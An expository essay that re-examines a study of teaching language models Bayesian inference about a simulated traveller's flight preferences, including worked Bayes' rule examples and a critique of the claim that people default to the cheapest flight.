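# Picking the cheapest: one-feature rules and Bayesian inference when little is known about what someone wants

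## Inferring what someone wants from what they chose

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they choose. People do it when they buy a present or recommend a restaurant, and economists and marketers do it with data on what consumers buy. But quite different wants can lead to the same choice. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch. If hers is the only box with an eggplant sandwich, she probably likes eggplant. If it is also the only box with a cookie, she may have put up with the eggplant to get the cookie.

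In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had people predict which flight a stranger would choose. When people had little evidence, they tended to fall back on simple rules such as always picking the cheapest flight. A language model trained to imitate Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical method for revising beliefs on new evidence, did not seem to do this. The preprint dates from March 2025, and the final version was published in *Nature Communications* in January 2026.

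### Weighing several features, or looking at one

Flights differ in features such as price, duration, number of stops and departure time. The flights on offer form a choice set. If one flight is best on every feature that matters to the traveller, the choice is easy. Usually, though, the cheap flight is slow or leaves at dawn, and the traveller needs a way to choose.

Goh and Stevens (2021), in *Attribute-based choice*, describe two ways a customer could reach the same choice in a café that sells a small cup for $3.50 and a large one for $3.75. The customer can work out an overall value for each cup from its size and price, and take the large cup because its value is higher. Or the customer can compare the prices, find hardly any difference, then compare the sizes and take the large cup because it is larger.

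The textbook way to work out an option's overall value is a weighted sum. The chooser multiplies each feature by a weight for how much it matters, adds up the results, and takes the option with the highest total. A weight is negative if the chooser prefers less of that feature, as most people do with price. A person's full list of weights is their preference profile, which Qiu and colleagues call a reward function. A strength can make up for a weakness, so a traveller who cares about both time and money will accept a longer flight if the discount is big enough.

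A one-feature rule doesn't allow such trade-offs. A traveller who chooses by price takes the cheapest flight, however many hours another would save. Psychologists study a closely related rule called the lexicographic heuristic, in which a person picks the option that is best on the most important feature and uses the next feature only to break a tie. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define a heuristic as an efficient mental process that ignores part of the information. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, list among their field's main findings that the same person may weigh features on one occasion and take a shortcut on another. Shortcuts become more common, for instance, as the number of options grows.

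It can be impossible to tell from someone's choices whether they used a one-feature rule or a weighted sum. A weighted sum with all its weight on price always picks the cheapest flight, as the one-feature rule does. The two methods can also match when the other weights aren't zero. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) states a theorem about yes-or-no features. If each weight is larger than all the smaller weights put together (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), the weighted sum performs exactly as well as a rule that stops at the most important feature on which two options differ. The match is looser for flights, because price is not a yes-or-no feature and a tiny saving can be outweighed by a huge difference in duration. Still, in most choice sets, a person who puts a heavy weight on price will choose the same flight as someone following the price rule.

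### Choosing for oneself and predicting someone else

Most research on the lexicographic heuristic is about people choosing for themselves, where a good choice is one that fits what the chooser wants. Someone who buys the cheapest ticket without looking at the duration may not care about the duration, in which case the choice is not a mistake.

Prediction is a different task because it has a right answer, which is the option the other person actually takes. Here, the user is the person whose preferences are in question, and the assistant is the person or program that has to predict the user's choice. Either of them may use a one-feature rule. If the user chooses by one feature, a good assistant should find that out. The assistant may also predict by one feature. For example, under what may be called the fixed price rule, the assistant names the cheapest flight whatever the user chose before,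 even if the user would pay extra to leave early.

The observation about flights concerns the assistant. Qiu and colleagues simulated the users by computer, and every user chose by a weighted sum. Findings about how people buy their own tickets therefore do not necessarily apply to the assistant. The same is true of findings about "one-reason decision making", Gigerenzer and colleagues' term for rules that use a single clue to predict facts, such as which of two cities has the higher rate of homelessness. That task does resemble the assistant's in one respect, since both involve predictions that can be wrong.

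*Learning and making novel predictions about others' preferences* (Vélez, Leong and colleagues, 2016) tested how well people predict one another's choices, using 32 invented films that varied in tone, setting and genre. Participants watched someone choose between pairs drawn from 16 of the films, then predicted the same person's choices among the other 16. When the "person" was a simulation with fixed weights that always chose the better film, participants were right 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With a real person, they were right 57% of the time. A statistical model that estimated weights from the same choices reached only 59%, so the real choices evidently held little usable information.

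In the same experiment, Vélez and colleagues estimated how far each participant's predictions followed the other person's past choices and how far they followed the participant's own taste in films. The largest cluster of participants relied on the past choices alone. A smaller one relied entirely on their own taste, and some people mixed the two. Relying on one's own taste makes some sense when little is known about the other person, since tastes overlap. But an assistant who names the cheapest flight may be thinking mainly of what the assistant would buy.

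### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference uses a choice as evidence about preferences, following a fixed series of steps. For example, suppose a user chooses flight A, which costs $150 and takes 2 hours, over flight B, which costs $400 and takes 9 hours. Suppose also that only three preference profiles are possible: only price matters, only duration matters, or both matter equally.

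The prior is the probability that the assistant gives each profile before seeing the choice. The likelihood is the probability that a user with a given profile would make the observed choice. The posterior is the probability of each profile after the choice. To calculate it, the assistant multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the sum of the three products, so that the results add up to 1. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next choice. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026), by van Steenkiste and Linzen, who also co-wrote the flight study, describes this cycle for a general audience.

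Flight A is both cheaper and shorter than B, so a user with any of the three profiles would choose it, and the likelihood of that choice is 1 for each profile. If the assistant began with a probability of 1/3 for each profile, those probabilities stay the same. The choice would be evidence against a preference for long or expensive flights, but it doesn't distinguish among these three profiles.

Jern and colleagues use sweets to make the same point, that a choice reveals more about someone's tastes the more it depends on them. Almost anybody would take a bag of four different candies over a single candy of another kind, so that choice reveals little about how much the person likes any one of the four. Picking one candy over four single alternatives reveals a good deal.

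The assistant must now predict whether the user will choose flight C or flight D. C costs $200 and takes 8 hours; D costs $350 and takes 3 hours. A user who cares only about price would choose C, and one who cares only about duration would choose D. For a user who cares about both equally, dollars and hours need a common scale. If prices range from $100 to $1,000 and durations from 30 minutes to 20 hours, we can map each range onto 0 to 1 and give both features a weight of −1.

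| Flight | Price | Duration | Scaled price | Scaled duration | Total, both weights −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150 | 2 hours | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.13 |
| B | $400 | 9 hours | 0.33 | 0.44 | −0.77 |
| C | $200 | 8 hours | 0.11 | 0.38 | −0.50 |
| D | $350 | 3 hours | 0.28 | 0.13 | −0.41 |

(The totals use unrounded figures.) D has the higher total, so this user chooses D. With equal weights on these scales, an hour is worth about $46. C is $150 cheaper but takes five hours longer, so it saves only $30 per extra hour.

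So one profile predicts C and two predict D. With equal priors, D has a probability of 2/3 and the assistant should name D. But suppose the assistant believed from the start that most travellers care about price, and gave the price profile a prior of 60% and each of the others 20%. The choice of A over B doesn't change these probabilities, so C has a probability of 60% and the assistant should name C, the cheaper flight.

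Both assistants applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence. They disagree because they started from different priors, which Bayes' rule does not supply. Jern and colleagues note that in real life a prior can reflect what people tend to like, such as cookies more than eggplant. A prior can reflect a preference for low fares in the same way. The Bayesian Assistant, the program that Qiu and colleagues use as their standard, normally starts with equal probabilities for all the profiles it considers. That suits their simulated users, because every profile is equally common among them.

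An assistant with the fixed price rule also names C, without doing any of this arithmetic. We therefore can't tell from the single prediction "C" whether the assistant used a rule or an inference. Van Steenkiste and Linzen write that language models without special training often default to simple heuristics, "like assuming everyone wants the cheapest option", but an assumption about what everyone wants could just as well be a prior.

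### What happens when the user picks the dearer flight

The two accounts give different answers once the user does something unexpected. If the user takes D, the likelihood for the price profile is 0, because a user who cared only about price would never choose D. That profile's probability falls from 60% to 0, and the other two rise from 20% to 50% each. For another pair like C and D, the Bayesian would now pick the faster flight, while someone following the fixed price rule would still pick the cheaper one.

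That clean separation depends on a strict likelihood, which assumes that users always choose the option with the highest total. The Bayesian Assistant uses one, so it rules out any profile that doesn't fit a choice. Jern and colleagues use a softer likelihood, in which people usually take the option with the higher total but sometimes do not, and the odds depend on how far apart the totals are. The probability of choosing an option is the exponential of its total, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. With the weights and scaled values from the table, a user who cares only about price still takes D about 46% of the time, because the totals are so close. After the user takes D, the probability of the price profile therefore drops only from 60% to about 56%.

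An assistant that sees a user turn down the cheaper flight could therefore name the cheaper flight again in the next round and still be following Bayes' rule, if it believes that people choose erratically. That belief is plausible, since participants in one experiment by Jern and colleagues did not expect other people always to choose what was best for themselves.

There is good evidence that people can make inferences of this general kind. In another experiment, Jern and colleagues showed participants 47 choices and asked them to rank these by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular item. The rankings agreed with a Bayesian model's predictions. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) found that even young children's inferences about what others like match a simple model of the same family. But Jern and colleagues deliberately told participants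 nothing about which items people generally prefer, and gave their model the same prior for every item. Their results therefore don't show how people make such inferences when they already have firm expectations, as nearly everyone does about air fares.

The flight observation therefore has more than one possible explanation. People who name the cheapest flight may be falling short of Bayes' rule by ignoring earlier choices that suggested a different flight. They may be following a sensible rule for scarce evidence, in which they ignore the earlier choices and lose little accuracy. Or they may have taken the earlier choices into account, but with so strong a prior about travellers that a handful of choices could not shift it. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how people use the user's earlier choices, and whether using them differently would have produced better predictions.

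## What people chose in the flight experiment

Qiu and colleagues recruited 720 paid participants through the website Prolific and had each one assist one simulated user. There were 48 users, so each had 15 human assistants. In each of five rounds, the participant saw the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights and recommended one. The screen then showed which flight the user preferred. The user's preferences stayed the same throughout. A button brought up the flights and right answers from earlier rounds, so participants didn't have to rely on memory.

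People also filled in a questionnaire before the first round and after every round, rating the user's preference on each feature from 1 to 5. For price, 1 meant a strong preference for cheaper flights, 3 meant no strong preference, and 5 meant a strong preference for more expensive ones. We therefore know something about what people believed as well as what they recommended. The questionnaire may also have affected the recommendations, since it listed all four features every time.

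After the fifth round, participants completed an attention check, an extra round in which the flights differed in only one feature. Qiu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed it. The median participant took just under eight minutes in total, or little more than a minute for each round and its questionnaire.

### The users and the Bayesian Assistant

A user's preference profile has four weights, one per feature, and each weight can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on departure time means a strong preference for leaving early, and 0.5 on price means a weak preference for paying more. There are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible profiles. Qiu and colleagues dropped the one with four zeros, a user with no preferences, which leaves 624.

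This population of travellers is unusual. Of the 624 profiles, 250 have a preference for expensive flights and 250 for cheap ones. Only two have a preference for a low price and no other preference (a price weight of −1 or −0.5, with zeros elsewhere). To pick the 48 users for the human experiment, Qiu and colleagues grouped the profiles by the overall size of their weights and sampled from each group in proportion to the number of profiles in it.

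The Bayesian Assistant handles these users in four steps:

1. It starts by giving all 624 profiles the same probability.
2. When the user chooses a flight, it deletes every profile that contradicts the choice, meaning every profile under which another flight would have had a higher total.
3. It averages the weights of the remaining profiles, feature by feature.
4. In the next round, it uses the average weights to work out a total for each flight, and recommends the flight with the highest total.

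Because the likelihood is strict, the remaining profiles stay equally probable, and Bayes' rule requires nothing beyond the deletions.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* that choosing by the average weights, as in step 3, maximises expected utility. The average profile needn't match any real user. A flight's total is a plain sum, so applying the average weights once gives the same answer as working out the total under every remaining profile and averaging the results.

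The flight with the best expected total can differ from the one the user is most likely to choose. To find the most likely choice, the assistant would have to count how many of the remaining profiles lead to each flight. An assistant that did so could in principle guess right slightly more often than the Bayesian Assistant, which Qiu and colleagues treat as the upper limit. In the example below, the two methods agree.

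### How often people were right

People's accuracy rose from 39% to 47% over the five rounds, compared with 33% for guessing. The improvement is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.002). If these percentages apply to all 720 people, about 58 more were right at the end than at the start. The Bayesian Assistant's accuracy rose from 58% after one round to 81% after five.

These figures are not exactly comparable. Qiu and colleagues tested the Bayesian Assistant on 100 new choice sets after each round, once it had seen the user's choice in that round. They scored people on the recommendation they made during the round, before they saw the user's choice. People had therefore seen four of the user's choices when they made their fifth recommendation, while the Bayesian Assistant had seen five when it scored 81%. The Bayesian Assistant's figures also cover all 624 users, not just the 48.

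The difference in timing matters more at the start. The appendix plots people's recommendations after zero to four earlier choices, and the statistical test compares round 1 with round 5. If the 39% is for round 1, people had no evidence about the user, and the Bayesian Assistant could only have guessed at that point too. The timing can't explain much of the gap at the end, because the Bayesian Assistant did better after one choice (58%) than people did after four (47%).

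As a second measure, Qiu and colleagues treated each person's questionnaire ratings as weights and worked out which flight those weights favoured. By the final round, this method was right 45% of the time, about as often as people's own recommendations. Its accuracy on new choice sets rose steadily from round to round, while that of the recommendations did not rise every time. Part of that difference is noise, because each person made only one recommendation per round.

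But people's recommendations often disagreed with their beliefs. In the final round, people recommended the flight their own ratings favoured only 42% of the time, compared with about a third expected by chance. So most people were not choosing flights by a weighted sum of the preferences they had just reported.

People's recommendations may not have matched their ratings because they used a one-feature rule, such as naming the cheapest flight even after rating the user as keen on early departures. They may also have filled in the questionnaire carelessly, or weighed all four features and made mistakes. A five-point scale is also a rough way to record a belief, and a small error in one rating can change which flight best fits the ratings. Qiu and colleagues do not report how many of the mismatched recommendations were for the cheapest flight.

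### The example with the cheapest flight

In a short qualitative analysis in the appendix, Qiu and colleagues write that people "tend to favor simpler heuristics when there is limited evidence", such as "always choosing the cheapest flight". Their evidence is a table of 45 recommendations, covering three choice sets for one of the 48 users. The experiment produced 3,600 recommendations in total if all 720 people completed five rounds. Qiu and colleagues don't report how often people recommended the cheapest flight across the other 47 users.

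The user in the example strongly prefers to leave early, weakly prefers a short flight, and doesn't care about stops or price. The table reports people's recommendations as percentages, which we can convert to counts because each of the 15 people accounts for 6.7%.

| Set | Flight | Departure | Duration | Stops | Price | User's choice | People who named it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5:12 PM | 30 min | 1 | $190 | ✓ | 10 |
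| 1 | 2 | 3:36 PM | 12 hr 12 min | 2 | $460 | | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 10:00 PM | 10 hr 15 min | 2 | $640 | | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6:48 PM | 4 hr 24 min | 1 | $370 | | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 7:36 AM | 16 hr 6 min | 1 | $100 | ✓ | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 10:00 PM | 20 hr | 0 | $550 | | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 10:00 PM | 30 min | 1 | $280 | | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 8:24 PM | 30 min | 0 | $910 | | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6:00 AM | 8 hr 18 min | 0 | $370 | ✓ | 6 |

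People recommended the cheapest flight 10 times out of 15 in set 1 (Flight 1), 5 out of 15 in set 2 (Flight 2) and 9 out of 15 in set 3 (Flight 1). That is 24 of 45 recommendations, well above the 15 expected from guessing, so people leaned towards the cheapest flight.

But only five of the 15 people named the cheapest flight in set 2, so at most five can have always named it, and possibly nobody did. At least four of the nine who named it in set 3 had named a more expensive flight in set 2, so they were not following the fixed price rule.

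Other simple rules fit the table about as well. People who recommended the shortest flight and used price to break ties would have named Flight 1 in all three sets. Flight 1 got 25 of the 45 recommendations, one more than the cheapest flight did. Those 25 would also fit a habit of naming the first flight listed. With so few choice sets, we can't tell whether people preferred low fares, short flights or the first option.

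Set 1 is particularly uninformative about the role of price because Flight 1 was cheaper and shorter than both alternatives, had fewer stops, and left only 96 minutes after the earliest flight. Anyone with ordinary ideas about what travellers like would have named it, whichever features they looked at.

Qiu and colleagues contrast people with Gemma 2 9B, an open-weights language model from Google, after fine-tuning it on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones, a method they call Bayesian teaching. They write that this model "does not seem to exhibit this behavior". It predicted the user's choice correctly in all three sets, but in sets 1 and 2 that choice was the cheapest flight. The model therefore picked the cheapest flight two times out of three, a slightly higher rate than people's 24 out of 45. In set 2, it picked the cheapest flight, at $100, while two-thirds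 of the people did not.

Van Steenkiste and Linzen's remark about the cheapest option concerned language models, so the claim about people depends heavily on this one table.

### Working through the example with Bayes' rule

To judge whether people departed from Bayesian inference, we need to know what the Bayesian Assistant would have recommended. Qiu and colleagues don't publish its recommendations for this example, but we can calculate them from the flights in the table. They also don't say whether the sets are rounds 1 to 3, in that order, but we assume so for now.

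Prices and durations keep their 0-to-1 scales from the earlier example. Departure times from 6:00 AM to 10:00 PM, and stops from 0 to 2, also become numbers from 0 to 1. In set 1, Flight 1 has 0.7 for departure, 0 for duration, 0.5 for stops and 0.1 for price. Flight 2 has 0.6, 0.6, 1 and 0.4, and Flight 3 has 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.6.

In round 1, the Bayesian Assistant has no evidence. Its average weight on every feature is 0, because each profile that favours a low value has a matching one that favours a high value. All three flights total 0, so it has to pick one at random. The ten people who named Flight 1 therefore cannot have fallen short of its standard.

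The user then chooses Flight 1. If we call the weights on departure, duration, stops and price *d*, *t*, *s* and *p*, a profile is compatible with this choice only if Flight 1 has a higher total than each of the others:

- Flight 1 beats Flight 2 if 0.1*d* − 0.6*t* − 0.5*s* − 0.3*p* > 0
- Flight 1 beats Flight 3 if −0.3*d* − 0.5*t* − 0.5*s* − 0.5*p* > 0

A user who cared only about leaving early would have taken Flight 2, which left at 3:36 PM, so we rule out that profile. A user who cared only about low prices would have taken Flight 1, so we keep that profile. Checking all 624 profiles this way leaves 246.

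The choice gives the Bayesian Assistant a good reason to think that the user likes short flights and few stops, and a somewhat weaker reason to think that the user likes low prices. It reveals almost nothing about departure time, because Flight 1 left neither earliest nor latest. Here are the average weights before each round and the totals that they give:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
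| Profiles still possible | 624 | 246 | 77 |
| Average weight on departure | 0 | −0.08 | −0.75 |
| Average weight on duration | 0 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| Average weight on stops | 0 | −0.40 | −0.35 |
| Average weight on price | 0 | −0.32 | −0.56 |
| Total for Flight 1 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.04 |
| Total for Flight 2 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.18 |
| Total for Flight 3 | 0 | −0.70 | −0.30 |
| Bayesian recommendation | any | Flight 1 | Flight 3 |
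| People's commonest recommendation | Flight 1 | Flight 1 | Flight 1 |
| User's choice | Flight 1 | Flight 2 | Flight 3 |

In set 2, the Bayesian Assistant recommends Flight 1, which costs $370 and takes a little over four hours. People also recommended Flight 1 most often. The user actually chose the $100 flight, which takes 16 hours, but the evidence so far didn't point to it. Of the 246 remaining profiles, 99 lead to Flight 1, 77 to Flight 2 and 56 to Flight 3, while 14 produce a tie. People's recommendations split in similar proportions, with six for Flight 1, five for Flight 2 and four for Flight 3. Fifteen people are too few to make much of the resemblance, but their answers in set 2 don't suggest poor reasoning.

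The fine-tuned Gemma recommended Flight 2 in this set. If the order of the rounds is right, it was correct here because it chose differently from the Bayesian Assistant. Flight 2 was the Bayesian Assistant's second choice, which fits a pattern Tsvilodub and colleagues found in the same model. On test items where Gemma's recommendation differed from the Bayesian Assistant's, Gemma gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to the Assistant's last choice.

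### Where people and Bayes' rule part

The user's choice in set 2 is much more informative than the choice in set 1. Flight 2, which the user chose, left about 11 hours earlier than Flight 1, took nearly 12 hours longer and cost $270 less. On a scale from 0 to 1, the saving is 0.3 and the extra time is 0.6. For price alone to explain the choice, the user would have to weight price more than twice as heavily as duration. The largest possible weight is 1 and the smallest above zero is 0.5, so this works only for users who don't mind long flights at all. Under equal priors, a preference for early departure is the more likely explanation.

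Only 77 profiles remain after set 2, and 72 of them include a preference for leaving early. In set 3, Flight 3 leaves at 6:00 AM and costs $370, while Flight 1 leaves at 10:00 PM and costs $280. The 16-hour difference in departure time easily outweighs the $90 saving. Of the 77 profiles, 67 lead to Flight 3, 7 lead to Flight 1, and 3 produce a tie between them. So the Bayesian Assistant recommends Flight 3, which has at least an 87% probability of being right.

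Six people also recommended Flight 3, but nine recommended Flight 1, the cheapest. Set 3 is the only one of the three sets in which people's most common recommendation differed from the Bayesian Assistant's, and the only one in which the fine-tuned Gemma did not recommend the cheapest flight. The contrast between people and the model therefore depends on nine people's answers to this one set.

Even these nine may have been using what they had seen in the first two sets, where the user chose the cheapest flight both times. No other single feature accounts for both choices. The shortest flight and the flight with the fewest stops were right only in set 1, and the earliest flight was right only in set 2. Someone looking for one feature that explained the user's behaviour would have settled on price, and would have been using that evidence when they named the $280 flight in set 3.

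This user didn't care about price and chose the cheapest flights for their other features. The Bayesian Assistant gets set 3 right because it considers combinations of preferences, and nearly all the combinations that fit both choices include a preference for early departures. Users who care only about low prices account for 2 of the 77 remaining profiles. An assistant that initially believed such users were common would give them a probability much higher than 2/77, and could predict Flight 1 while still following Bayes' rule.

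The nine recommendations therefore have at least two possible explanations besides the fixed price rule. Some people may have learned a one-feature rule from the user's choices, and others may have combined those choices with a belief that most travellers want to save money. We can't tell these explanations apart from the counts alone, although at least four of the nine people had not been naming the cheapest flight all along. Individual records would show whether the people who switched to the cheapest flight did so after seeing the user take it.

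### How much depends on the order of the rounds

All this assumes that the table lists the first three rounds in order. Each user had five rounds, so the table leaves out two, and its three sets could come from any of the five.

The same 77 profiles remain after sets 1 and 2 in either order, because a profile has to fit both choices. If only one of those sets came before set 3, the Bayesian Assistant still recommends Flight 3 in set 3. The margin is wide after set 2 alone but narrow after set 1 alone, when the totals are −0.28 for Flight 3, −0.34 for Flight 1 and −0.36 for Flight 2. But if set 3 was round 1, there was no earlier evidence, so every flight would tie and people's preference for the cheapest would not conflict with the Bayesian Assistant.

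The order matters more for set 2. If the rounds ran set 1, set 3, set 2, the Bayesian Assistant would have seen the user choose a 6:00 AM flight in set 3 and would recommend the 7:36 AM flight in set 2. The fine-tuned Gemma predicted that flight too, so its one apparent departure from the Bayesian Assistant would disappear. This order would also change how we interpret people's choices. Nine of them would have named the cheapest flight in set 3, seen the user turn it down, and then mostly avoided the cheapest flight in set 2, which only five named. They would have been right to drop the idea that the user wanted low fares, but wrong about which flight the user would choose, since the cheapest one was also the earliest.

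How we treat ties makes less difference. The counts above leave out any profile under which the chosen flight only tied for the highest total. Qiu and colleagues' simulated users pick at random in a tie, so such a profile could have produced the choice. Keeping those profiles leaves 265 after set 1 and 93 after set 2, and doesn't change the recommendations for sets 2 and 3.

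## The view that people fall short of Bayes and a trained model comes closer

Qiu and colleagues treat the gap between people's 47% accuracy and the Bayesian Assistant's 81% as a shortfall. In their view, Bayes' rule is the right way to learn from a user's choices, and the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy is the best we can expect from any system. People and language models both fall short of that standard, but training can bring a language model much closer to it. They were not trying to reproduce human behaviour, and they write that for most purposes an AI assistant should reason as well as possible rather than copy people's departures from Bayes' rule.

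### The models before training

Qiu and colleagues tested eight original models, meaning models not yet fine-tuned on flights. The three smallest, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, were right 37% or 38% of the time after five rounds, barely better than guessing or than their own results after one round. The larger models varied. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% after one round to 51% after five, and Llama 3 70B from 45% to 58%. Llama 3 70B finished ahead of people and improved more than they did. The claim that original models stop learning after one round fits the small models much better than it fits Llama 3 70B.

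Qiu and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B to think step by step, gave it the flights as plain numbers, and extended the interaction to 30 rounds. None of these changes helped, and its accuracy never rose above 39%. They also gave it the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the user's preferences, so that it only had to pick the flight that best matched them, but it was still right only 38% of the time. So the original Gemma was poor at working out what the user wanted, and it also couldn't turn a description of those wants into a choice of flight.

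### Two ways to train an assistant

Qiu and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a set of examples of the desired behaviour. They compared two kinds of examples, prepared in nearly the same way:

1. For each of the 624 simulated users, they generated ten dialogues of five rounds each, or 6,240 dialogues in total. In each round, the dialogue lists three flights, gives an assistant's recommendation, and then reveals the user's choice.
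2. For oracle teaching, the assistant in the dialogue knows the user's preferences and always recommends the flight the user will choose. For Bayesian teaching, the recommendations come from the Bayesian Assistant, which knows only the user's earlier choices and is often wrong, especially in the early rounds.
3. They trained the model to predict the assistant's words. Its errors on the rest of the dialogue did not count.

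They applied both methods to the three small models. Here is how often each model predicted the user's choice after five rounds, including on two tasks that were not part of the training:

| Task | Model | Original | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
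| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Web shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Web shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

On flights, Bayesian teaching closed almost nine-tenths of the gap between the original Gemma and the Bayesian Assistant. All three models also did better than people after training, having done worse before it.

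The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, but the features are price, rating, amenities and distance from the centre. Web shopping is less similar, because the products are real and come with written descriptions, and a user might want a machine-washable shirt or gluten-free food. Nobody can easily list every possible set of preferences, so there is no Bayesian Assistant to compare with. Instead, Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma directly on shopping dialogues, which raised its score from 54% to 84%. Training on flights alone raised it to 73%, nearly two-thirds of that gain.

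### Why wrong recommendations can teach more than right ones

Surprisingly, a model learns more from an assistant that makes mistakes than from one that is always right. The second choice set in the earlier example suggests a reason. After one choice, the profiles still possible were divided among all three flights. The Bayesian Assistant recommends Flight 1 to all these users because it has the same evidence about each of them. An oracle recommends Flight 1 to some, Flight 2 to others and Flight 3 to the rest, so a model trained on the oracle is learning from answers it could not have worked out from the dialogue up to that point.

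With unlimited examples, this shouldn't matter much. A model trained to predict the oracle's answers scores best by giving each flight the probability that the user will choose it, which is what Bayesian inference calculates. But with limited examples, each oracle answer is like a single random draw from those probabilities, whereas the Bayesian Assistant's answer is the same for everyone with the same history (except when flights tie, as they all do in round 1). This explanation is plausible, but Qiu and colleagues didn't test it directly. They report that adding more training examples brought no significant improvement, which counts against it somewhat. However, they don't say whether they tried this with oracle teaching.

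They did test two other explanations, using Gemma. One was that any mistakes help, because they stop a model from fitting its training examples too closely. To check this, they made the oracle recommend a random wrong flight 40% of the time, roughly the Bayesian Assistant's average error rate. Gemma's final accuracy was then 45%, compared with 61% after training on the perfect oracle. Random mistakes made the training worse, so the Bayesian Assistant's mistakes must be useful because they follow from the evidence.

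The other explanation was that the Bayesian Assistant passes on a prior that is exactly right for these users. Qiu and colleagues therefore trained Gemma on two versions of the assistant with wrong priors. One used the original Gemma's stated expectations about travellers, and the other reversed them. Final accuracy was 71% with the first and 66% with the second, compared with 76% with the correct prior. The prior makes a difference, but even the reversed one gave better results than oracle teaching.

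### A trained model against untrained people

The trained models had a large advantage over the human participants. Their training included 31,200 recommendations covering all 624 users in the test, though with different flights, while each person interacted with one user for five rounds.

Those dialogues could teach a model about the users as well as about inference. The Bayesian Assistant assumes that users choose by a weighted sum, that they never make mistakes, and that a taste for expensive flights is as common as a taste for cheap ones. The last assumption is false for real travellers, and someone new to the task has no reason to make it. The original Gemma did worse with users whose preferences were far from what it expected, but this was no longer true after Bayesian teaching. Gemma may have learned to follow the evidence, or to expect unusual users.

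The experiment with wrong priors suggests that learning how common each profile is accounts for only part of the improvement. But those versions of the Bayesian Assistant still assumed that users judge options by a weighted sum and never make mistakes. The hotel task can't separate the two kinds of learning either, because its users follow the same pattern. Shopping is a better test of general skill. The advantage of Bayesian over oracle teaching was smaller there, at 12 percentage points for Gemma, 7 for Llama and 3 for Qwen, compared with 13 to 15 on flights.

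The results show that a small language model can learn to do this task well, but not that it reasons better than a person would after similar practice. Qiu and colleagues ask how much more closely people could be taught to follow Bayes' rule. An experiment could test this by giving people several practice users before the one they are tested on.

### Inference or another shortcut

The trained Gemma agrees with the Bayesian Assistant about 80% of the time, but it may not be inferring preferences. It could have learned some other rule that usually gives the same answer.

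In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B evidence about an uncertain outcome and asked separately for a probability and a decision. When they trained it by rewarding only good decisions, its decisions improved but its probabilities hardly did. They suggest that the model learned a shortcut that bypasses beliefs. Bayesian teaching and oracle teaching also train a model only on its recommendations.

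One way to look for a shortcut is to have a model rate the user's preferences. Qiu and colleagues did this and used the ratings to pick flights, as they had with people's ratings. For Gemma, the accuracy of these picks rose from 48% before training to 72% after Bayesian teaching, and Llama's results were almost identical. For Qwen, it stayed at about 35%, even though the accuracy of Qwen's own recommendations rose from 37% to 68%. Either Qwen had information about the user that its ratings didn't reflect, or it was recommending flights without working out the user's preferences.

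Another way is to vary how much there is to learn, which Qiu and colleagues did by picking choice sets that were more or less informative. They measured the information in a choice by how much it raises the logarithm of the probability given to the user's true profile. In the earlier example, that probability rose from 1/624 to 1/246 after set 1 and to 1/77 after set 2, so the gains were 0.93 and 1.16 (in natural logarithms).

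With highly informative sets, the Bayesian Assistant became almost perfect. The original Gemma did no better with informative sets than with uninformative ones. Gemma after Bayesian teaching improved as the sets became more informative, then levelled off. Its stated beliefs also shifted more after more informative choices, until the information became large. Gemma after oracle teaching levelled off sooner. Qiu and colleagues conclude that even the better of the two taught models only approximates Bayesian inference. A person using the fixed price rule would not respond to how informative the sets were.

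Qiu and colleagues made some simulated users choose the wrong flight at random. When between 10% and 60% of choices were wrong, the trained Gemma predicted more accurately than the Bayesian Assistant it was trained to imitate. The Bayesian Assistant's strict likelihood permanently rules out a user's true profile after a single mistake, so its accuracy is an upper limit only for users who fit its assumptions.

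### Looking inside the trained model

Tsvilodub and colleagues (two of whom, Qiu and Linzen, also worked on the flight study) examined the internal workings of the same trained models. By their demanding standard, a genuine Bayesian decision maker should make the recommendations that Bayes' rule supports, have the right beliefs about the user, use those beliefs to make the recommendations, and weigh the options correctly in doing so. Their main results are for Gemma.

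In the fifth round, Gemma after Bayesian teaching made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% after oracle teaching. Its recommendations were more likely to differ when the Bayesian Assistant was uncertain. The correlation between its uncertainty and the Bayesian Assistant's was 0.61, compared with 0.30 after oracle teaching.

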